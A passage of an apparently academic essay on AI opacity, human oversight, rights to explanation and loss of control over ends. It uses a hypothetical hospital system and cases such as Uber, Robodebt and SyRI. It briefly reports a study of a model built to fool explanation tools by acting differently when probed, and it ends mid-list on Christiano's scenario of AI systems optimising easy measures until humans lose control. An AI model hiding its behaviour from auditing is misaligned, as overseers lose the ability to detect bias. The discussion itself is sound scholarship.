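A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would probably include a system like A.

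Article 14 requires much more than a stop button. Its first requirement, which resembles the tracing condition, is that overseers understand what a system can and can't do. An engineer could explain that without knowing why the system made a particular choice. The weakest requirement is awareness of automation bias. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. A doctor who knows about the bias can still accept A's choice at the end of a long shift.

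In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that most relied on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't reliably provide. He also thinks these policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Similarly, Susienka writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the makers of the risk tool COMPAS didn't intend courts to use it alone, but that courts often have.

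Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case. At the hospital, producing that evidence would mean planting known errors among A's choices in a simulation and counting how many the doctors caught. This is a reasonable demand, and the test would cost little compared with the trial the hospital has already run. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify a test of this kind.

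### Blame without power

People who oversee a system but have little control over it can still be blamed when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

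In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

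Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and might otherwise have braked in time, so she had some control over the outcome. But her job was to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene, and to react within seconds when it did. Kozlovski points out that naming her as the responsible person would not satisfy the tracing condition. The system would have to be designed so that she had the training and a realistic opportunity to do her job.

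*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this idea to companies that let AI write software. It argues that an organisation should assign responsibility only to people who have both the ability and the authority to control the outcome. An organisation that names one person as responsible while another has control "preserves the gap by design". A doctor is in this position if she has four minutes for each of A's choices, no information about its weaknesses and a manager who questions every override. A court can blame her because she signed, but her signature does not make the patient any safer.

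Someone can still be to blame. Zhu and colleagues say that ignorance does not necessarily excuse an organisation that had a duty to acquire the knowledge it lacked. The hospital chose A, set the four minutes and could have tested whether four minutes was enough. If a patient dies because of an error that a doctor had no realistic chance of noticing, the board is more to blame than the doctor.

### Testing, monitoring and the power to withdraw

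If people are poor at reviewing individual decisions, they may do better to control the system as a whole. They could test A before using it, limit what it may do, monitor its results and withdraw it if the results get worse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she had to approve every message, but if she only looked at overall patterns, she would find out about a breach of confidence too late.

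Baum and colleagues propose that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and that she inspect its records afterwards and revise the rules. She must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This makes the person who could set the terms responsible, which avoids Elish's problem. The hospital could also limit A to approved drugs, make it respect every recorded refusal, and require it to hand over any patient unlike those in the trial. The commander who launches a shell over a small area also controls the shell by setting limits.

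Regulators already control medicines largely in this way. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck could stop selling the drug without knowing how it caused them. But in 1999 the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues had warned that drugs of this type might promote clotting, because they suppress a substance that helps to prevent it. Understanding how the drug worked gave people a reason to look for the harm five years before the trial confirmed it.

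The hospital's own monitoring would work well against a large, general failure. Suppose the death rate under System A rose from 6% to 8%. With 5,000 patients a year, the extra deaths would, on average, exceed two standard deviations of normal variation after about 560 patients, or six weeks. By then, about 11 more people would have died than expected. The board could then switch to System B, provided the hospital's doctors still had the skills to work with it.

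Failures that affect only a small group are much harder to see. Suppose A began to choose badly for one patient in 50, and the death rate in that group rose from 6% to 20%. The hospital's overall rate would rise by only 0.28 percentage points, and would take nearly six years, and about 80 extra deaths, to show the change as clearly. If the hospital kept separate figures for that group, it would have strong grounds for suspicion after about a dozen patients. If it kept separate figures for 1,000 groups, chance alone would produce roughly 20 false alarms at that threshold. Someone who understands the illness can judge which groups to watch and which alarms to take seriously.

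So the reply is mostly right about A as a whole. People can meet the tracing condition and much of the tracking condition if they know what A does, where it has been tested and how the illness behaves, even without knowing why A ranks one drug above another. The first half of claim 5 is too strong if "understanding" means knowing why A ranks the drugs as it does, but much more plausible if it means understanding the illness, because people need that to set sensible limits or interpret the results.

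Controlling A as a whole still gives a doctor little control over an individual patient's treatment. She can check that A has respected the patient's refusal and that the patient resembles those in the trial. If A then selects a drug she wouldn't have chosen, she can follow it without knowing why A chose it, or override it and probably be wrong. With B, she might see that the system avoided a drug because of a kidney test, and know that the laboratory had mixed up the samples. But B's survival rate already includes the lives doctors saved by catching such mistakes during the trial, and it was still two percentage points lower than A's. Control over individual cases can therefore justify choosing B only if future mistakes will differ from those in the trial, or if patients have a claim to that control for reasons other than survival.

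## Explanation and what people are owed

A patient recovers on the drug that System A chose for her, then asks her doctor why A chose it. The doctor can tell her that A keeps more patients alive than any other method the hospital has tried, but not why it chose that drug. According to the second half of claim 5, the hospital owes her more than this. She can't complain about the result, and careful monitoring of A may have protected her as well as anything could, so her complaint would have to be that the hospital treated her for reasons nobody can give her.

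### Three answers to "why?"

Suppose a lender's software rejects a woman who wants to borrow £10,000. If she asks why, the lender could tell her how the software reached its decision, for example that it gave weight to her postcode. It could justify the rejection by showing that she couldn't afford the repayments. Or it could tell her what she could change, for example by saying that it would have lent her £8,000.

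Advice about what to change can reveal very little about the decision. Suppose a lender requires 40 points, and gives one point for each £1,000 of income and five for each year in the same job. An applicant who earns £20,000 and has been in her job for two years has 30 points. She could reach 40 by staying two more years or by earning £10,000 more. The lender could mention only the pay rise, which she has no hope of getting, and still be telling the truth. She wouldn't learn from either piece of advice why years in a job should matter.

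### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) cites the philosopher Alex London's point that doctors often use treatments they don't fully understand. Aspirin and lithium are familiar examples. The argument extends to System A on three premises: medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, careful trials are a better guide to what works, and patients die when doctors prefer a less accurate method. So in medicine, demonstrated accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

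Good evidence supports the first premise. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. In later trials, women lived just as long after smaller operations. In 1996 researchers stopped an American trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A early. They had expected the supplements to prevent lung cancer, but the people taking them were developing more of it.

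These cases show that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a treatment works, but stated reasons can still help critics test it. Bernard Fisher, who led the American trials of smaller operations, had a rival theory of how breast cancer spreads. Because surgeons had explained why they removed so much tissue, he could work out what would follow if they were wrong and test it. A's choices give a critic much less to test.

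*Inscrutable processes* takes a similar view outside medicine, arguing that people should judge a process they can't follow by whether it achieves the ends they use it for. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who understands heat. Likewise, a court that lacks the expertise to judge a matter may accept another court's ruling without examining the reasoning. The paper assumes that the process works and that its ends are justified.

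In these examples, someone follows guidance towards a goal that she shares or has good reason to share. In the loan case, the lender follows the guidance, not the rejected borrower, and the software may serve the lender's goals very well while doing nothing for the borrower's. A patient at the hospital is more like the child, because A is meant to keep her alive, so the case for accuracy is much stronger for her than for the borrower.

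### Justification without the causal story

Some philosophers think people should want a justification for an output and shouldn't care how it arose. Suppose the patient is a violinist, and the drug A recommends is less likely than the alternatives to numb her fingers. A doctor who tells her this has given her a reason to take it. She would learn less from hearing that A had relied on a pattern in her blood results that nobody can interpret. To challenge the choice, she would have to argue that another drug was better for her, and an odd pattern inside A wouldn't prove that.

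For a single patient this is fairly convincing, but it can fail for a group. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used patients' predicted medical costs to rank how much care they needed. Black patients had lower medical costs than equally sick white patients because less was spent on them, so the software rated them as needing less care. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

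A doctor could have given a good justification for selecting almost any patient the software chose, since most were ill and extra care would have helped them. The injustice was to the people it passed over. Finding it required knowing part of how the software produced its outputs, which was by predicting costs, and also comparing costs with illness. A hospital that wrote a sound justification for each of A's choices could miss the same kind of fault.

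### Planning ahead and answering back

Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On the account of causation he uses, a poor reference explains why someone didn't get a job if improving only the reference would have changed her chances. He argues that anyone to whom a system is opaque therefore also doesn't know how to influence its decisions before it makes them.

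The rest of the argument is that people run their own lives partly by preparing for important decisions about them, for example by choosing a degree or driving carefully. They can't prepare for a decision if they don't know what it depends on. Vaassen imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that picks people for government jobs from a questionnaire and does so more reliably than any alternative. He argues that applicants would still be unable to plan, even if such an algorithm were fair and people could have its results checked by another method. A better score wouldn't remove this objection, because applicants still wouldn't know what the decision depends on.

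It applies less to the hospital. The patient can't prepare for A's choice by changing her kidneys, and she would want to influence A only to get the drug most likely to save her. But if the hospital used A to decide who received a liver transplant, and drinking in the previous six months counted against people, they would need to know in time to stop. Even then, they would need to know only about the facts they could change.

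Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends the broader claim that people have a right to explanation. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that people have a right when it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes tolerable burdens. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks people have a strong claim to these abilities in hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid.

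One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, DC, introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. Schools fired teachers partly because of their scores, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that fired teachers need only evidence that something went wrong. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. The employers all used personality tests, and all rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who could do this, and the word "red" wouldn't tell them what the test measured or why an employer thought it mattered.

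Vredenburgh therefore asks for the rule and the reasons for it. To plan, she thinks, people also need to know what generally causes the result the rule rewards, whereas Vaassen's account concerns what causes the software's output. A borrower who learned that the software favoured people with several bank accounts could open another one without becoming any better at repaying, whereas one who learned that lower debts make repayment more likely could reduce her debts. Vredenburgh's version gives people less reason to game the metric, but they may still be turned down if the software relies on something else.

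Vredenburgh also has to show that the right wouldn't be too burdensome. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. She proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. For a complex algorithm, she suggests that engineers build a simpler model whose outputs match the original's and explain that model instead. Rudin's objection that such imitations are sometimes wrong is serious here, because Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful. People with unusual cases would probably be among those given false explanations, and they may be the most likely to need an appeal.

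### Whether there is a right at all

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an automated decision or of the system as a whole. They conclude that such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or less effective than other ways of getting what people want from it. They also object that its supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable areas of science policy. A government that sets a pesticide limit, for instance, may rely on models that few citizens could follow. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, agrees that the explanations people want are hard or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

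Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity alone doesn't rule out a right, though. Courts let all defendants see the evidence, even though few are acquitted because they saw one particular document, since nobody can tell beforehand who will need it. The comparison helps Vredenburgh only if explanations are easy to provide and usually true. For a system like A, the hospital may have no true explanation to give.

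### Government by those who know best

A patient can usually go to another hospital, but nobody can choose another tax office. Danaher's argument about government by algorithm starts from a problem raised by the political philosopher David Estlund, who asked why the wisest people shouldn't rule. In Danaher's version, the case for letting them rule is:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
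2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at knowing which these are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when an elite holds the authority.

Estlund rejects the conclusion without denying that some people know more. He thinks a government has to justify its procedures to people in terms they can understand and could reasonably accept, and superior knowledge doesn't guarantee such a justification. Danaher notes that experts may be unable to put their own reasons into words.

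Danaher considers algorithms instead of experts. He argues that legitimate public procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both. To illustrate how algorithms reduce that room, he describes Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Books may sit next to kitchen appliances, and workers need a route from the algorithm to find anything. They know that the system saves space, but they can't follow how it works.

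Danaher says that sort of general knowledge, such as knowing that a tax algorithm picks out likely evaders, isn't enough for citizens. He argues that a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine the factors it uses when it coerces them, though he doesn't ask for every detail. He also doubts that people should simply resist these systems, since an algorithm could help an understaffed tax agency find evaders and might be less biased than its officials. His argument therefore identifies a drawback that a government could sometimes be right to accept.

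Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, replies by asking what we can expect voters and policymakers to know. He argues that Danaher's threat has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments still seem to have good reasons to use algorithms to support their decisions. The question about knowledge is a problem for Danaher because very few people could explain how their country calculates pensions. If legitimacy required citizens in general to understand the procedures, much of ordinary government would fail the test too. Danaher can reply that a pension rule is open to anyone who makes the effort. That makes access the requirement, and an algorithm could meet it if independent experts could examine it and report their findings.

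*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, the reply which argues that opacity is wrong only because it leads to other wrongs, adds that algorithms don't seem to have duties to the public in the way that human rulers do. Critics would then need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. This may be true of a society that an algorithm governs by itself, but in existing governments an official decides to use the algorithm and sends out the demands for payment. She still has duties to the public when she uses software.

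### What officials owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, centres his argument on those duties. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. It normally has to serve a justified purpose, follow proper limits and procedures, and belong to people who have a right to use it. In his view, that right comes from authorisation by those subject to the power, usually through democratic processes.

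Lazar argues that people can't limit officials' power or withdraw their authorisation if they can't tell how officials are using that power. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret computer system and keeps no record of whom it picked. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you have no way of knowing that she is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. The example is persuasive, but a badge and a public register would solve the problem without explaining how the computer picked her.

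Lazar also argues that someone who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks the same is true of a community that has no idea why its officials decide as they do. The analogy doesn't fit System A, because its success in a long trial wasn't luck. Citizens who voted to use A because it saved more patients would understand their reason for choosing it, even though they couldn't know why it chooses a particular drug.

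Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. They needn't explain every decision to everyone, but they must be able to explain the system well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using power properly. Citizens would need to know:

- which rules officials are applying, and what data the system learned from;
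- whether the result changes when only a person's race changes;
- whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the decision;
- who made the important choices, and who authorised them to do so.

Lazar also wants to know whether an engineer chose arbitrarily between equally good models that would have treated a person differently, which is a real possibility if there are many near-best models. The hospital could answer nearly all of this by testing A and keeping proper records. The demand that officials reach the right decision for the right reasons is the hardest to meet, because tests may not reveal A's reasons. Still, Lazar's duty would rule out using A in secret much more clearly than using it at all.

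### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much even a basic explanation can matter. From the mid-2010s, the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the software often took a person's income for the year and divided it by 26. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, so the software assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had earned nothing. It would then treat some of her benefits as a debt.

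The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. In 2019 it conceded in court that one such debt was invalid, and in 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Lazar observes that the scheme's errors disproportionately affected the people least able to afford them, and that an explanation of its decisions showed it was applying a rule it had no right to apply.

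The calculation was simple arithmetic, so finding this fault didn't require interpreting a neural network. Many people who received a demand didn't know that the software had averaged their income. If the letter had said so plainly, the fruit picker could have seen that the rule didn't fit her. Vredenburgh uses the same case to argue that knowing the general method is often enough for people to contest a decision, even without a record of how officials reached it.

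A supporter of Taylor's approach could reply that the government should have checked the outcomes. It could have compared a few hundred debts with people's payslips and found the error at once. But a government that measures its success by the money it recovers has little incentive to look for debts that aren't real. The people it accused had a strong incentive to look, and some still had their payslips. An explanation would have let them check the debts themselves. This seems to me a better reason for the duty to explain than the claim that outcomes can't reveal the fault.

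The Dutch government's SyRI system, which combined data from tax, benefit and other agencies to flag people who might be committing fraud, was harder to examine because the state wouldn't disclose its risk model. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, largely because nobody outside could adequately check the system. Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability* cites the judgment as an example of how even judges can struggle to understand what they are reviewing. The ruling fits the view that opacity undermines legitimacy through another wrong, since the court relied on the right to private life and didn't declare a separate right to an explanation.

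### The law in Europe

EU data protection law gives people a right to some explanation. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit and rated her too great a risk. The law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and she asked the Austrian courts to enforce that right.

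In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and in a form she could understand, so a formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that the company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right.

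This right covers how a result arose and, in part, what would have changed it. It doesn't require the company to show that the result was correct. The suggested answer also has the same weakness as the points example, because a company could choose to describe a change that would have altered the result but is useless to know about.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A doctor's signature might therefore not take a hospital outside the rule if the doctor approved nearly everything A selected.

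Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right, which applies even when a person makes the final decision with help from AI. Anyone who is significantly affected by the decision and thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage, unless other EU law already provides it. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 86 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

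System A would probably fall outside Article 86, which doesn't cover AI in regulated products. A rejected borrower may therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than a patient whose life is at stake. Lawmakers may have assumed that product testing and doctors' existing duties protect patients. The difference also makes some sense if borrowers and lenders have conflicting interests while patients and hospitals mostly don't.

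### Whether explanations help people judge

These rights are worth much less if an explanation persuades people without helping them judge whether a decision is right. Vaassen cites research in which people trusted a result more when they had a plausible explanation of it, but more trust is an improvement only when the result is trustworthy.

A reason may need to contain very little to persuade people. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to push in at a photocopier. When she had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said it was because she had to make copies, which added no information. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the uninformative one, and 42% agreed if she said she was in a rush. People seem to have listened more carefully when agreeing meant a longer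 wait.

Bad explanations can mislead people even when the stakes are high. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. Without AI advice, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a normal AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with highlighting, a difference that could have been chance. The highlights sometimes marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but evidently too few clinicians recognised this as a sign that the advice was unreliable.

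Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate flat prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much to take in.

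In contrast, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In a difficult maze, checking whether a marked route hits a wall is much less work than finding a route yourself. A medical explanation can work the same way if it points to a fact that is easy to check on the chart, such as "She has kidney failure". But a coloured patch on an X-ray may take as much skill to assess as the whole X-ray.

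The hospital might add a program that writes a medical argument for each of A's choices. Suppose a system picks the best drug 95% of the time, and its doctor is convinced by 90% of the arguments for right choices and 60% of those for wrong ones. When an argument convinces her, the chance that the choice is right rises only from 95% to about 97%. When it doesn't, the chance is still about 83%, so she wouldn't have enough reason to overrule the system on that ground alone. If only 10% of the arguments for wrong choices convinced her, the chance after an unconvincing argument would fall to about 68%.

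People can also design explanations to mislead. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that judged defendants by race alone but behaved differently on the artificial cases that two popular explanation tools use to probe a model. The tools then attributed its decisions to harmless facts. The same year, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed people a bail model that used race and gender. People were much more willing to trust it if they saw an explanation that matched its outputs closely but omitted both. It is therefore risky to rely on an explanation that an organisation produces after making a disputed decision.

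*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even when they only approximate a system's reasoning, because they can improve clinicians' practical understanding of what the system does, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The small gain from the normal AI's highlights in Jabbour's experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. However, an explanation can be useful to a doctor without being true for every patient, so usefulness is the lower standard. An approximation that is usually right can help a doctor who sees hundreds of cases learn where A tends to fail, and still give a particular patient a false account of her own treatment.

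Nearly all of these experiments tested people who were using a system rather than people subject to its decisions. A rejected borrower may examine an explanation more critically than a paid volunteer, because she has a reason to want it to be wrong. She may also know facts that the lender doesn't. But she has only her own case to go on, so she couldn't detect a pattern like the one Obermeyer found.

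The patient who asks why A chose her drug should therefore get an honest answer, which may be that nobody knows. The hospital can tell her how patients like her have done, which facts A had about her, whether changing any of them would change its choice, and what the alternatives would mean for her. She could use that information to correct an error on her chart or refuse the drug. An invented reason might reassure her more, but it would make her less able to judge whether to take the drug.

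If a patient wants reasons that a doctor can check, the hospital could offer her System B and tell her that two more patients in every hundred die under it than under System A. She can give up any claim she has to those reasons, and most patients would probably do so for a better chance of survival. The hospital then couldn't justify imposing B on all of them by citing what it owes each one. But an individual patient can't waive what the hospital owes the public. Even if every patient chose A, a public hospital would still have to show why it used A, how it had tested it and who had approved it.

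## Control over ends: whether people still decide what is pursued

A public hospital could test System A every year, answer its patients honestly and let its board vote on every change, and still lose control of its purpose. Suppose the board spends ten years raising the survival rate. One year it moves nurses from rehabilitation to intensive care, and another year it closes the physiotherapy unit to pay for new monitors. Each decision is sensible, and the board could have rejected any of them. By the end, the hospital gives patients' ability to walk much less weight than their survival, although no board member ever decided that it should.

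According to the last part of claim 5, people who don't understand the processes they rely on lose control of ends as well as decisions. That would matter less if people lost nothing by it when the results were good, and philosophers have a thought experiment to test whether this is so.

### The result machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a tank in which electrodes would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you believed it was real. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and not just feel that we have done them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with something real. He then imagined other machines to supply what the tank lacks, including a result machine that produces any result you would have produced in the world and makes your contribution to any joint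 activity.

With the result machine, the novel exists and people read it. Nobody has to deceive the user, so the usual objection to the experience machine, that life in it is an illusion, doesn't apply. Nozick still found all these machines disturbing, because of "their living of our lives for us". In 1989 he added that people want to explore reality and change it themselves, and want their choices to be real.

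Welfarists, who judge outcomes only by how well people's lives go, can reply that nothing need be missing when a machine achieves a person's goal for her. Suppose a woman wants her town to have a hospice, and a machine produces the one she would have spent eight years setting up. The dying get the same care, and she has eight years for something else. If she complained that the machine had taken something from her, her neighbours could fairly say that the purpose of the hospice was to care for the dying.

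The reply works less well when doing the thing is part of what someone wants. A father who wants to bring up his daughter doesn't get that from a machine that produces the adult she would have become. Many welfarists can agree that he has lost something, since they think a life goes better when people get what they want or achieve things. Only welfarists with a narrower view, such as the view that nothing matters except how lives feel, have to say he has lost nothing if he feels just as happy. Nozick goes further and says contact with reality matters whether or not people want it, but that claim is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts it.

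The machine also weakens control over ends. Suppose the woman would have visited dying people while planning the hospice, learned that most of them wanted to die at home, and set up a home nursing service instead. By definition, the machine produces the nursing service. But she never made the visits, so she gets something she doesn't yet want, for reasons she hasn't learned. The more she uses the machine, the more it serves the person she would have become without it. If engineers made it follow her present wishes instead, she would get the hospice she would have abandoned. Either way, she no longer revises her aims in the light of what happens.

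A real system would also have to infer what she wanted, perhaps from her behaviour. Schmer-Galunder gives a reason to doubt such inferences in her account of the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's work on Balinese cockfights. Men staked large parts of their annual income at even odds on a bird that was visibly outmatched. They did this to show loyalty to their allies and save face, but a program that tracked only the money would classify them as bad at betting.

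### Step counters and law schools

People can also stop revising their aims while doing everything themselves. Nguyen, in *Value Capture*, describes one way this happens. Value capture occurs when three conditions hold:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardised or numerical.
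- That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their practical reasoning in that part of life.

One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they put steps first because they had a number only for steps, and that they never decided steps were more important than art or friendship.

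His main case is the US News & World Report ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on research, some on corporate law and some on helping poor communities nearby. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and had to think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. The ranking formula gave most weight to new students' grades and test scores and to graduates' employment. A school that put its effort into something else fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions.

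Nguyen doesn't think this shows that the rankings captured the schools' administrators, who may have hated them and followed them only to survive. His example of capture is the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about rank itself and took the best school to be the highest-ranked one. If the rankings disappeared, an administrator might know what she wanted to do instead, but an applicant who had never worked out what he wanted from law school would not.

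Using a metric doesn't have to lead to capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a daily number of steps, then ask after a few months whether she feels better, and change the target if she doesn't. A future immigration lawyer might want a well-ranked school for the influence it would give her, but choose a lower-ranked one that teaches the work better. Both still judge the number by a fuller aim. Capture can be hard to notice in oneself. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging every article she writes by its citations. A doctor at the hospital could say that he cares about patients' lives as a whole, and still call every week with few deaths a good week.

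### Why ready-made values might fit badly

Nguyen objects to capture because of its effects. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to aim for by trying out goals and noticing whether they are interested and happy or bored and listless. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of climbing harder and harder routes, and it made him miserable. He began to enjoy himself after he switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could. A person whose values are captured takes a goal ready-made and doesn't adjust it in this way.

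Institutions have good reasons not to let people adjust their metrics. The English once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only someone who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it more useful to a distant official but less informative about whether a family can live on it. Similarly, if every hospital defined recovery to suit its own patients, the government couldn't compare hospitals.

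People can lose control over what they pursue even when they choose the metric themselves. Nguyen and his colleagues in the humanities agreed on targets to present to their university, including 5% more academic posts. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but they had no way to track it over the years. Everyone took part in the decision, but the need to agree on something countable still shaped what they asked for, an effect Nguyen calls value swamping.

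He accepts that the loss is sometimes worth it. Countries that want to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates need a precise target that they all share, so they can't tailor it to each community. He proposes pursuing some values on the largest scale and leaving others to small groups or individuals. The health service might require every hospital to report survival in the same way, but let each ward decide with its patients what else counts as getting better.

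A critic can object that people often want to be captured. They buy a step counter because they know a score will get them to exercise, and overcoming weakness of will seems to give them more control over their lives. Nguyen replies that consenting to a package isn't the same as shaping what is in it, and that agreeing to a value that fits badly doesn't make it fit better. But if the argument against capture is only about its effects, it doesn't apply to someone who thrives on her step count. It shows that capture is risky, and the size of the risk depends on how often standard goals suit people.

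His climbing story is also slight evidence against his theory. He had taken on a standard goal and still learned from experience, so people may escape capture more easily than the theory suggests. The evidence on applicants is also limited, because it comes partly from online discussions, and people who discuss rankings online may care about them more than other applicants do. Some applicants also had a sound practical reason to care, since employers look at rankings.

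Value capture is also a problem for claim 5, because it can happen without opacity. People know how a step counter works, and that clarity is part of its appeal. System B's reasons wouldn't protect against this either if the clinicians checked each one against the patient's chart but never asked whether survival was the right aim. As with the town's flood wall, people need to understand the choice of aim, and they can follow every step of the process without understanding it.

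### When easy measures steer institutions

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that something similar could happen to a whole society. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If you want to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't do, because no quick measurement tells you whether you have succeeded. You have to understand what you are doing. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, builds on this difference as follows:

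1. Trial and error can achieve any goal that people can easily measure over a short time.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, and does less for goals that are hard to measure.
3. Human reasoning about the future therefore has less and less influence compared with systems that pursue measurable goals.
4. As those systems improve, the measures come apart from what people wanted.
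5. People correct the measures for a while, but the job eventually becomes too complex for them, so they hand it over to trial and error with an easy measure of its own.

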